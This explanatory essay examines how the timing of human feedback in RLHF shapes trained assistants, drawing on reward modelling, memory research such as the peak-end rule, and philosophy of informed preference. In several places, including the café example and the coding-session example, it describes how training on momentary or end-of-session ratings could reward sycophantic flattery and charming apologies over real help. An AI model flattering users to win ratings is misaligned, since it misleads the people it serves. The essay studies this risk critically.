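# Momentary, remembered and reflectively endorsed judgments in human feedback for AI

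## What a human rating records, and when

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' outputs. Developers use it for assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude because nobody can write a formula for a good reply, but most people can pick the better of two replies. Raters usually pick within moments of reading. The same person may judge a reply differently at the end of the conversation, after acting on it, or after learning more and thinking it over, so the trained model depends on which of these judgments the developer collects.

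A *momentary judgment* is a rating given while reading a reply or directly afterwards. A *remembered judgment* is a rating of a past conversation or period of use, made from memory. *Reflective endorsement* is approval that a person gives, or would give, after careful thought and with the relevant information. A *rater* is anyone whose judgment of a reply a developer collects. The *user* is the person who asked for the reply and lives with its consequences. The user is sometimes also the rater, but they are often different people.

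### From a choice to a trained model

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to leave a salaried job and open a café. Reply A warmly encourages the user, praises the idea and suggests some first steps. Reply B gives the likely rent and how many new cafés close. A rater reads both and chooses A.

The developer collects many thousands of such choices, on all sorts of requests, and fits a *reward model* to them: a second model that takes a request and a reply and returns a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, calls it the backbone of reward modelling:

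$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B))}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two replies. Equal scores give a 50% probability that a rater chooses A. A lead of 1 for reply A gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The gap can also be estimated from raters' choices. If 80 out of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(80/20)$, or about 1.39. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The scores change a lot after a choice that the model gave a probability of 10%, but hardly at all after one it gave 95%.

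The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a high score means only that a reply is better than the alternatives. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter, that the chosen reply need not be correct, only preferred to the other one shown. The strength of a rater's preference is mostly lost too. Some developers let raters mark on an eight-point scale how much better one reply is, but reduce the mark to a win or loss before fitting, so a rater who finds reply A slightly nicer counts as much as one who finds reply B alarming.

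The next stage is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a loop in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the developer's reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies, among other things, and the weight given to each affects the result. A reward model, rather than a person, scores most of the replies in this loop. It extends the pattern it found in earlier choices, so a preference for encouragement in the café case can carry over to replies to someone who wants to leave a job to write a novel.

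The score depends only on the request and the reply, not on who chose or when. Lambert regards this as a basic flaw in the method. A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947 justifies a single scale of value only for preferences that meet certain conditions of consistency. Lambert argues that the preferences in RLHF meet essentially none of them, because they drift during and after labelling and change with the framing of the question. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert also objects that reinforcement learning developed around rewards that stay fixed. Whether or not the whole criticism is right, if opinions of a reply change over a year, the reward model will reflect whichever opinion the developer happened to collect.

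### What people still rate in 2026

People no longer supply all the comparisons. In mathematics, a program can check which of two answers is right and build the pair without a rater. For questions with no checkable answer, such as the one about the café, developers often have another AI model judge the responses using a written specification of how the assistant should behave. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its specification a constitution, and said in January 2026 that Claude uses it to construct training data, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a document the company trains toward and evaluates against.

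*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes an AI judge used to test finished models, not to train them. A grader model reads the Model Spec, a short conversation, the reply under test and a rubric that explains what compliance means in that case. It scores the reply from 1 to 7 five times, and the reply passes if the median is 6 or 7. Human judgment entered earlier, when researchers reviewed each of the 596 prompts and its rubric, and people labelled sample replies by hand so that the team could check the rubrics' verdicts against those labels.

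Anthropic still pays workers through outside platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study largely from Anthropic, write that human feedback still plays a central role in this stage of training and that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. Lambert writes in the textbook chapter that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with its human preference data and collection methods fully published.

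### Who rates, and at what point

What a rating can record depends mostly on who gives it and when. The grid below shows three kinds of rater at four moments.

| Rater | On reading | At the end of the conversation | After acting on the reply | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator | Which reply looks better as an answer to a stranger | How the whole exchange reads | No outcome of the annotator's own; at most a report of someone else's | A more careful opinion about someone else's situation |
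| User | How the reply strikes the person who needs it | How the session went, from memory | How things turned out, luck included | Whether the user, now knowing more, approves of the advice |
| Expert | Errors and omissions that a layperson would miss | Whether the exchange met professional standards | Whether the result was foreseeable | A considered professional view, still of someone else's life |

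The familiar ways of collecting feedback fall in the two left-hand time columns. In Anthropic's early research interface, an annotator talked with the model and chose between two possible answers, and could also add notes and rate the conversation overall. ChatGPT has shown some users two answers side by side, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Lambert notes that in real conversations developers normally collect a preference only on the final prompt. Even a rating of the whole session relies on memory, and psychologists have found that such memories are shaped most by the most intense and the last moments (the peak-end rule).

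OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reports that the company worked with over 90 physicians to build rubrics for judging long conversations. The physicians decided in advance what a good conversation should contain, without waiting for a patient's outcome. According to the same post, OpenAI also tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. This records behaviour over time, not judgment, because people return both to things that help them and to things they wish they used less.

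Paid annotators don't live with the outcome of the reply they choose. An annotator may even have written the question about the café as part of the job, but has no savings or lease at stake. Suppose that 55 of 100 annotators choose reply A today and 52 of the same 100 choose it a year later (invented numbers). The change can come from inattention, shifting taste or further thought about the two texts, but not from how the café fared, because the annotators had no café. Users who change their minds over the same year may have learned how the rent affected their savings. The second ratings from both groups look the same in a spreadsheet, but a developer would be wrong to treat stable annotator ratings as evidence that users will stay satisfied.

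One argument against having users do all the rating is that it could encourage *sycophancy*, the tendency of an AI to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy or good advice. Lambert reports a question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes the prompt should also judge the replies. A stranger to the conversation has less reason to enjoy the flattery in it, but also knows less about the case. A conversation over many turns also has to go on in real time and cannot easily wait for somebody else's rating. Separating the two roles may well make momentary ratings more honest, but it doesn't help with the later columns of the grid, because only the user can report what the advice did.

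### The café at four moments

Suppose that 1,000 users ask the café question. Half receive reply A and half receive reply B, and each rates their reply out of ten at four moments: on reading it, at the end of the conversation, two years after deciding, and finally after a month studying the accounts of comparable cafés. **All the numbers in this table are invented.** The share in the fourth column comes from repeatedly drawing one user from each group and counting how often the user with reply A gave the higher rating. The last columns show the resulting gap in Bradley-Terry scores and the reply that training would favour.

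| When users rate | Average for A | Average for B | A rated higher | $r_A - r_B$ | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On reading | 8.5 | 6.8 | 80% | +1.39 | A |
| At the end of the conversation | 8.0 | 7.2 | 65% | +0.62 | A |
| After acting | 4.9 | 6.3 | 35% | −0.62 | B |
| After reflection | 4.8 | 6.9 | 25% | −1.10 | B |

The users and the texts are the same in every row, and still the sign flips. A developer who collects only the first row gets an assistant that encourages people, with every choice in the data correctly recorded. (Whether momentary approval really misleads in this way is a matter of evidence, which invented numbers cannot supply.)

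Each user in the example saw one reply. A rater can compare A and B directly when reading them, but nobody can both open the café on A's advice and stay in the job on B's. Later ratings of the two replies therefore have to come from different people, and the developer has to pair them afterwards, as above. These ratings also reflect differences in the users' circumstances, such as a rich aunt or a bad landlord. Such differences average out with enough users and a random split between the replies, but ordinary product data may not have a random split.

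The lower rows do not give the right answer by definition either. Some users who stayed in their jobs after reading reply B would have run a good café. They never find this out, so they cannot mark B down for it, and for that reason alone, ratings given after users act may lean towards caution. In a town where rents fell that year, the third row might favour A.

Pooling comparisons from different moments doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting reward model doesn't match the users' opinion at either moment. If the developer mixes equal numbers of comparisons from the first and last rows, reply A wins 52.5% of them and the gap shrinks to 0.10, so the reward model scores the two replies almost equally.

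### What raters have been asked to judge

A developer could try to narrow the gap by telling raters which moment to have in mind. Buyers and vendors of preference data agree on detailed instructions for each task, but Lambert says in the lecture that labs normally don't release them. Two public sets, both several years old, don't specify a time horizon.

In the simpler set, Lambert's *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023) told raters to mark on a scale from 1 to 8 which of two responses was more helpful, and defined helpful as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Raters were to think about which response they would prefer to get from the chatbot, do some light research on unfamiliar topics, and watch for incomplete answers. For the café question, an annotator with no plans for a café is therefore asked which reply would be nicer or more useful to receive. The instructions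 neither suggest nor rule out thinking two years ahead.

Lambert drew partly on the other set, which OpenAI wrote in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It has pages of guidance on ranking replies by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. This guidance does cover consequences, since bad real-world advice counts as a harm and raters had to take extra care where the stakes were high, as in medical or legal questions. A conscientious rater could prefer reply B on those grounds. But the instructions do not specify a period over which to look for harm, and in borderline cases raters were to choose the reply they would rather receive from someone trying to help with the task. OpenAI also had raters put helpfulness to the user first while they were producing the training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of it only in the final evaluations.

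Developers' specifications for their models now include the longer horizon. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should consider a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests, and that reliance on the assistant is acceptable where the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". That is close to the last column of the grid. OpenAI said in its August 2025 post that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment", but did not explain how. An AI judge that ranks the two café replies by such a standard still has to predict what the user will come to think, because the user has not yet resigned when it ranks them.

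## Experienced and remembered utility

Ratings of a whole conversation rely on memory. Psychologists have compared people's memories of an experience with reports they gave during it, and the two differ in fairly predictable ways. The evidence comes mostly from studies of pain, film clips and holidays. The term *utility* is borrowed from economics, where it means, roughly, how good or bad an outcome is for a person.

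### Five meanings of utility

A man with severe amnesia owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. He never remembers the shock, so each morning he has no preference between them. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, use this example against the habit, standard in modern economics, of inferring utility only from choices. By that method the two toasters are equally good for the man, although one of them hurts. For Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century philosopher in the title, utility meant pleasure and pain. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors wanted to make that older meaning measurable, and they distinguish five notions:

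| Notion | What it is | For someone fixing a program with an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Decision utility | The weight of an outcome in a person's choices | Which assistant the user opens next time |
| Instant utility | How good or bad a moment feels | The irritation of reading the fourth reply |
| Total utility | Instant utility added up over an episode | All the irritation of the session, by strength and length |
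| Remembered utility | How good or bad the episode seems in retrospect | The user's rating of the session afterwards |
| Predicted utility | A belief about how an episode will feel | How irritating the user expects the next session to be |

Kahneman and colleagues use *experienced utility* as a family name for both instant and remembered utility. It is clearer to keep the term for how an experience feels while it lasts, because the interesting cases are those where feeling and memory disagree. (Predicted utility has errors of its own, since people often misjudge how they will feel.)

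Ratings of AI replies fit this scheme only loosely. When a rater picks reply A over reply B, the developer observes a choice, so a reward model's scores are closest to decision utility. A momentary judgment of a single reply resembles instant utility in its timing, since both come from the middle of the episode, before the person has to sum it up in one verdict. But it is not quite a report of instant utility. A programmer who learns from an assistant that the login page has a serious security hole may hate reading the reply and still give it a thumbs-up.

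### Adding up the moments

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would record a person's pleasure continuously as a curve. The area under the curve would be the quantity of happiness between two dates. Total utility is the same idea:

$$U = \int_0^T v(u(t))\,dt$$

Here $u(t)$ is instant utility at time $t$, and $T$ is the length of the episode. The function $v$ converts the reported numbers into a scale on which adding makes sense. If a step from 2 to 3 already means as much as a step from 7 to 8, the formula works without $v$. Then, with one rating per minute, the total is the sum of the ratings.

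Kahneman and colleagues prove that, given some technical conditions, total utility must have this form if it satisfies three assumptions. The first is that adding a stretch of time that feels neither good nor bad does not change total utility. The second is that making any moment feel better never makes the whole episode worse. The third, *separability*, is that replacing one part of an episode with a better part always improves the whole, whatever came before or after it. Together they imply *time neutrality*, which means that only the amount of time at each level of feeling matters, so ten bad minutes count the same at the start of a session as at the end.

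Kahneman and colleagues hold that separability applies to feelings but not to activities. Whether a strenuous walk or a book is the better way to spend an afternoon depends on whether one spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. But the walk is less pleasant after tennis, so its instant utility is already lower, and there is no need to count the effect of the tennis again.

That answer works only if earlier events matter solely because they affect how later moments feel. Suppose two programming sessions contain the same feelings for the same lengths of time, but in one the program goes from broken to working and in the other from working to broken. Anyone who thinks the first session went better for the user has to reject the theory, because it gives both the same total. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, regards separability and time neutrality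 as perhaps the theory's most philosophically problematic assumptions.

Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, points out that patients who rate their pain during a medical procedure may also feel fear, hope or curiosity, which a pain scale can miss. Adding up such ratings then measures only pain. Kahneman and colleagues claim less for their theory than Bentham's name suggests, because they apply it only where someone has separately judged that feelings are the right standard for an outcome.

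### Cold water

The best-known evidence that memory departs from total utility comes from a cold-water experiment. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students each complete two trials. In the short trial, the student held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenters warmed the water to about 15°C, which most students still found unpleasant. Half of the students did the short trial first. Throughout both trials, they used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. The average rating was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, then fell by 2.65 during the extra 30 seconds in the long trial.

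The students expected a third trial and had to choose which of the first two to repeat. The long trial included all the pain of the short one plus more, so nobody trying to minimise pain would pick it, yet 22 of the 32 students chose it. Among the 21 whose discomfort had fallen by at least two points in the last half-minute, 17 picked the long trial. Of the other 11, who had felt little or no improvement, 6 picked the short one. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 students chose the long trial.

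On average the students knew which trial had lasted longer, so forgetting doesn't explain their preference. Their choices had little to do with their judgments of duration, but closely followed which trial they remembered as causing less discomfort overall. After comparing the lengths, one student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Kahneman and colleagues call the preference a mistake, and doubt that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have chosen to stay in the water.

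The experiment illustrates *duration neglect*, the tendency for the length of an experience to have little effect on how people later judge it. It also illustrates the *peak-end rule*, according to which people judge an experience roughly by the average of how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end. The cold-water trials had similar peaks, but the long one had a better end.

The same pattern appears with much milder experiences. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 people pleasant and unpleasant film clips, in versions of about 45 seconds and about two minutes. Viewers used a knob to rate their feelings as they watched, then rated each clip when it ended. The peak-end average correlated with these later ratings at 0.77 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. After controlling for peak and end,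 the researchers found a correlation close to zero between a clip's length and its later rating. So people can neglect duration even when they rate a two-minute experience right after it ends.

### Colonoscopies

In *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments* (1996), the physician Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman reported on 154 people having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and 133 having a treatment that breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The colonoscopy patients reported their pain every 60 seconds and rated their total pain afterwards. Their procedures lasted from 4 minutes to over an hour.

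Patients' later ratings correlated at 0.67 with the average of their worst and final pain, but at 0.03 with the duration of the colonoscopy, even though the question asked for the total amount of pain. Kahneman and his co-authors illustrate this with two patients. Most observers think the second had the worse time, but the first, whose procedure ended much more painfully, remembered a worse experience. The doctors who performed the colonoscopies also neglected duration when asked whether the patient should have had more anaesthetic, and their answers were almost unrelated to how long the procedure took.

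These are correlations, so they don't show whether a doctor could change how patients remember the procedure by changing how it ends. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested this in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For about half of them, the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This is uncomfortable but usually hurts less than what comes before. The patients did not know which group they were in.

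| Measure | Standard procedure | With the added ending |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Pain in the last three minutes, 0 to 10 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered total discomfort, 0 to 10 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Called it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Came back for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The added ending had a modest but clear effect on memory, but its effect on behaviour is much less certain. Over a median of 5.3 years, the difference in return rates was small enough to be due to chance. After adjusting for patients' history, the reason for the examination and abnormal findings, Redelmeier and colleagues estimated that the added ending raised the odds of returning by 41%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 96%. The adjustment is reasonable because the standard group happened to contain more people with earlier colonoscopies and abnormal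 findings, who tend to return anyway. Still, the interval almost includes no effect, so the result is weak support for lengthening colonoscopies.

### How far the peak-end rule goes

The broadest test so far is a meta-analysis, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 174 effect sizes from earlier studies. It found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and later evaluations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). Duration had essentially no effect. But the plain average of all the moments predicted people's evaluations about as well as the peak and end did.

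The colonoscopy trial supports the same conclusion. Average pain correlated with remembered discomfort at 0.56, compared with 0.44 for peak pain and 0.33 for final pain. The last two figures are not a fair test of the peak-end rule, which combines peak and final pain, but they make it hard to believe that patients remembered only those two moments. Most episodes with a severe peak and a painful end are also bad on average, so ordinary data cannot easily separate the explanations.

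The evidence for duration neglect is stronger than the evidence that peaks and ends play a special role. An average also ignores duration, since an hour at a steady 6 and a minute at a steady 6 have the same average. In *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026) write that people generally judge an experience as though they had averaged its parts, when the best summary would usually be the sum.

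Peaks and ends have a less consistent influence on how people remember longer, more ordinary experiences. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, used over 131,000 reports from 1,889 people in daily life. Peaks and ends disproportionately influenced later ratings of well-being, but the size of the effect depended on the question's wording and on whether a peak meant a moment, a day or a week. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) describes earlier studies that suggest further limits. In one, peaks and ends lost their predictive power between three and seven weeks after the event, as people relied more on general knowledge about it. In another, which asked people in three countries to judge a whole day, the duration-weighted average predicted their judgments best and the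 end of the day had little effect.

A rating given right after a half-hour conversation is closer to the film clips than to these cases, but the peak-end rule may not apply to a rating of a month with an assistant.

### Spring break

People act on their memories even when those memories are unreliable, which is a reason not to collect only ratings from the moment. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003), in *What to Do on Spring Break?*, followed 41 students before, during and after a holiday. When prompted by handheld computers at seven random times a day, the students reported how they felt and whether they were enjoying the break. They also predicted their enjoyment two weeks beforehand and recalled it four weeks afterwards. A week after that, they said whether, knowing what they now knew, they would take the same trip again.

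In a study by Wirtz and colleagues, participants remembered their holiday as more enjoyable than they had found it at the time. They also remembered more unpleasant feelings than they had reported during the trip. Wirtz and colleagues suspect that people forget the neutral stretches, such as waiting for a bus, which makes the trip seem both more pleasant and more unpleasant in memory.

Enjoyment during the trip correlated with the wish to repeat it, but remembered enjoyment was the only direct predictor once the researchers added it to the statistical model. When a student's reports during the holiday differed from their memory of it, the wish matched the memory. The study is small, and it measured whether students wanted to repeat the trip, not whether they booked another. It also measured the memory and the wish only a week apart, so the same influences could have affected both.

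The colonoscopy trial is a harder test because it tracked what patients did over five years. Patients' memories of the procedure significantly predicted whether they returned, but the pain they reported during it did not. Of those who ranked it as the worst of the eight experiences, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad.

### A frustrating coding session

Suppose a user asks an assistant to fix a bug and, after each reply, rates the discomfort of that turn from 0 (none) to 10. In session X the ratings are 2, 4, 8 and 8, and the user gives up. Session Y starts with the same four turns, but the user continues. The assistant then suggests a clumsy workaround, and the user rates this fifth turn 5. Session Z is the same as Y except that the user rates the fifth turn 6. The final row puts the turns of session X in reverse order. All the numbers are invented.

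| Session | Discomfort at each turn | Total | Average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 8, 8 | 22 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| Y | 2, 4, 8, 8, 5 | 27 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| Z | 2, 4, 8, 8, 6 | 28 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| X reversed | 8, 8, 4, 2 | 22 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

Y contains everything unpleasant in X plus another unpleasant turn, so its total is worse. But its peak-end score is better, because its last turn is a 5 instead of an 8. If the peak-end rule holds, a user who went through both would rate Y better. Reversing the order of X's turns does not change the total, as time neutrality requires, but it improves the peak-end score from 8 to 5.

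The average also slightly favours Y, so a developer who averages ratings collected after every turn will prefer Y to X too. This reintroduces duration neglect even though users never rated the session from memory. Session Z helps distinguish the rules because its average is worse than X's but its peak-end score is better. People who rate Z above X are therefore probably giving the ending extra weight.

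The totals in the table treat all turns as equally long. If the first four turns take two minutes each and the fifth takes twenty, the total for X becomes 44 and the total for Y becomes 144, but both peak-end scores stay the same.

The totals also depend on which rating counts as zero. If this user feels neutral at 5, the fifth turn of session Y adds nothing and Y is no worse than X. If neutral is 6, the fifth turn is mildly pleasant and Y is the better session. A person's neutral point may also change. Mitrouchev gives the example of someone who becomes rich enough for caviar and no longer enjoys tuna as much. Similarly, a programmer used to an assistant that fixes most bugs at the first attempt might rate a second attempt 4 when they would once have rated it 1.

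The gap between total and peak-end score matters in training because an assistant can improve its rating without reducing the user's total discomfort. Suppose a competent assistant fixes the bug in two turns, which the user marks 2 and 4 for discomfort, giving a total of 6 and a peak-end score of 4. Suppose also that session X continues with a fifth turn, marked 1, in which the assistant apologises charmingly and praises the user's patience. The total for session X is then 23, almost four times as much discomfort, but its peak-end score is 4.5. Training on end-of-session ratings that followed the peak-end rule would reward the session with the charming apology nearly as much as the quick fix.

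### Rating each turn or the whole session

A rating at the end of a conversation is a remembered judgment, even if the user gives it immediately. The user has to combine many moments into a single number, and the film clips suggest that people do this poorly even for a two-minute episode with no real delay. Rating a single reply requires less summarising, although a very long reply still requires some.

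Paid annotators who read the transcript afterwards can make the same error. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people judged a stranger's unpleasant experience from discomfort ratings taken every five minutes. They considered the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it adds five more minutes of discomfort. The judges could see all the ratings and had no painful memory of the experience that could mislead them.

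Showing the episodes side by side greatly reduces the error. When people choose directly between written profiles of a long trial and a short one, they almost always avoid the extra pain. The error appears mainly when they judge one profile at a time. Annotators who see X and Y together would probably notice that Y is X plus another bad turn, but a user who has just finished Y has nothing to compare it with. Another remedy, which Kahneman and colleagues propose for episodes in general, is to ask separately how long the episode lasted and how it felt on average, and then multiply the two, though chat software already records the duration.

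A developer can find out how its own users judge a session by asking some of them to rate every turn and then the whole session. The per-turn questions need not distort the final rating, since such questions had little or no effect on it in the film and pain studies. But the way subjects judged episodes in those studies may not carry over to coding sessions. The subjects sat passively through short episodes that were either pleasant or unpleasant throughout, whereas a coding session has a goal and mixes hope with annoyance. If the session ends in failure, the user may discount the hopeful moments and judge by the outcome alone, a possibility that Kahneman and colleagues raise in the cold-water paper. The last turn would then count for more than it does under the peak-end rule.

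### Which should count

The practical case for remembered utility is that people can learn only from what they remember. If an assistant irritated a user last week, only the memory of that irritation can inform the user's decision to open it again. Kahneman gave a deeper reason in a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes. He said he had gradually become convinced that most people don't want to be happy in the sense he had spent years measuring, but want to be satisfied with their lives, which depends on what they remember and the story they tell about it. Remembering is also an experience. Read retells Kahneman's anecdote about a listener who remembers a beautiful recording of a symphony as ruined by a screech at the end. Such a listener may stay annoyed about it for years.

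Remembered utility, however, barely reflects how long an experience lasted, and time is much of what an assistant can save or waste. An assistant that wastes ten minutes could get the same rating as one that wastes two hours, if both are equally irritating. The students in the cold-water experiment relied on their memories and chose more pain for no benefit. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that duration neglect also helps explain why some addicts do not regret their addiction, because they remember intense pleasures better than long stretches of mild misery.

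That memory predicts choice is a good reason for a company to collect remembered judgments if it wants to know who will return. It is a weak reason to think that those users are better off, for the man with the toasters will return too. For a question about wasted time or frustration, the sum of the moments is the better measure, provided that the zero point is sound. For whether an evening of hard work on a program was worth it, the sum may be the wrong standard altogether. Read's example is Vincent van Gogh, or at least the van Gogh of legend, who might have preferred a life of struggle with painting to a happier and unremarkable one. (What is good for a person, if not only feelings, is a question for philosophy.)

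Both measures also stop too early, because instant utility covers only the conversation itself and a rating at the end can draw only on what has happened by then. In principle an episode can be longer. Kahneman and colleagues, for example, count a safari in Kenya together with the later evenings of showing slides to friends. Read objects that any episode shorter than the person's entire life will leave out some effects. A program can keep running after the coding session that produced it ends. The marks in the table would be the same even if session Y's code worked for years and session X's code later leaked customers' passwords.

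## Reflective endorsement and long-run interests

A user can enjoy a coding session, remember it fondly and still be worse off because the finished program leaks customers' passwords. Calling that session bad for the user requires a standard other than feeling or memory. Many philosophers base that standard on what the person would approve of after learning the facts and thinking them over.

### Wanting to want

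Someone who keeps chatting with an assistant at two in the morning, but wishes they wanted to sleep instead, has desires at two levels. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this structure in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Wanting another hour of chat is a first-order desire. Wishing to prefer sleep is a *second-order desire*, a desire about one's own desires. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work.

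Frankfurt cares most about the *second-order volition*, the wish that a particular desire be what moves a person to act. Someone can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, in order to understand the patients, without wanting to act on it.

Frankfurt compares two addicts who each want to take the drug and also want to abstain. The unwilling addict sides with the desire to abstain but takes the drug anyway. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't side with either desire. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, the unwilling addict's will "is not the will that he wants to have".

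Both addicts take the drug, so an observer who records only behaviour can't tell them apart. Counts of return visits have the same limitation, which a developer could overcome by asking users which of their desires they want to act on.

But second-order desires don't require knowledge. A user may fully endorse their ambition to open a café while wrongly believing that nearly all new cafés succeed. Second-order desires also aren't always wiser than first-order ones, since a person raised to be ashamed of leisure may want not to want an evening off.

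### The fully informed adviser

Peter Railton's 1986 account adds the missing knowledge by imagining an idealized version of an actual person, A. This version, A+, has complete and vivid knowledge of A's situation and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. Whatever A+ "would want his nonidealized self A to want" is good for A, according to a passage quoted in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Metapsychology's review of Railton's essays. Zhuang explains in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that Railton calls these desires a person's objective interests and holds that they rest on natural facts, not on anyone's opinion.

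Railton's example is a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk is hard to digest in that state. Lonnie-plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

The test has to be what A+ wants *for A*, rather than for itself, because the two are in different positions. A+ already knows everything and has no use for an AI assistant, but that doesn't mean A should stop asking questions. A popular example in this literature is a squash player who has just lost badly. A calm, rational version of the player would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But the actual player is angry enough to hit the winner with the racket if they get close, so the calm version would advise leaving the court.

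Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), uses a similar adviser to explain reasons for action. Roughly, a person has reason to do what a fully informed and fully rational version of them would want them to do. This question is broader than Railton's, because a fully rational adviser might tell the café owner to keep the staff on through a bad winter for the staff's sake, at the owner's expense. A user who, on reflection, approves of an assistant's advice may therefore approve because it seems fair or kind, so a developer can't assume from that approval that the advice serves the user's own interests.

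The idea of the adviser is fairly familiar. *On the limits of idealized values* points out that people already ask what they would think if they understood a situation better or weren't blinded by some emotion.

### Information, deliberation and standpoint

An ideal adviser differs from the actual person in at least three ways: the adviser knows more, has thought more, and views the decision from outside. These differences can favor different choices. Suppose the user with the salaried job scores keeping it as 0 and scores a successful or failed café by how good or bad it would be. The table adds these differences one at a time. All the numbers are invented.

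| What the judgment includes | Chance of success | Value of success | Value of failure | Expected value of opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's first impression | 80% | +10 | −10 | +6.0 |
| Plus information: most such cafés close | 40% | +10 | −10 | −2.0 |
| Plus deliberation: success would mean working every weekend | 40% | +6 | −10 | −3.6 |
| Plus an adviser's standpoint: embarrassment counts for less | 40% | +6 | −3 | +0.6 |

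The verdict changes twice. Deliberation without the information would have left it at +2.8, so a user who thought hard for a month without looking up any figures would still open the café. The last row is the most contestable, because a friend who cares about the user might well say that the embarrassment of failing will fade and shouldn't decide the matter, but the user would have to face the neighbours.

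Each ingredient suggests its own way of collecting feedback. A developer can add information by showing raters facts or an outcome before they rate, add deliberation by asking them to think through the consequences of a reply, and change the standpoint by telling them to rate as an informed adviser would. Asking again after a delay mixes all three, because in the meantime users may learn how things went, think about the advice, and calm down. If a rating falls from 8 to 5 over a year, the developer can't tell from the numbers alone which of these caused the drop, or whether the user has become a different sort of person.

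### Can one adviser know every life?

Choosing between two lives, say a monk's and a café owner's, seems to require knowing what each is like to live. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that no adviser could have this knowledge in a usable form, and that such accounts are unworkable. *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs the argument and divides the possibilities by whether the adviser lives the lives being compared.

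If the adviser only reads about the different lives, some of what matters may be missing, because no description can convey what certain experiences reveal. If the adviser lives them one after another, the earlier lives affect how the adviser experiences the later ones. Part of a villager's contentment may come from never having known a city, and an adviser who remembers twenty other lives can't experience that. The remaining option is for the adviser to forget each life before starting the next and regain all the memories at the end. But the adviser then has the verdicts of many different selves and no obvious way to choose among them.

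Several replies lower the standard that the adviser must meet. In a thesis the essay describes, Stephen Campbell argues that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, much as people compare ice cream flavours well enough for ordinary purposes. In another, Anton Tupa doubts that the inside view is needed at all, since knowing what something is like does not amount to judging how good it is. A commenter on the essay accepts that informed selves may disagree about which of two lives to recommend, in which case perhaps neither life is better.

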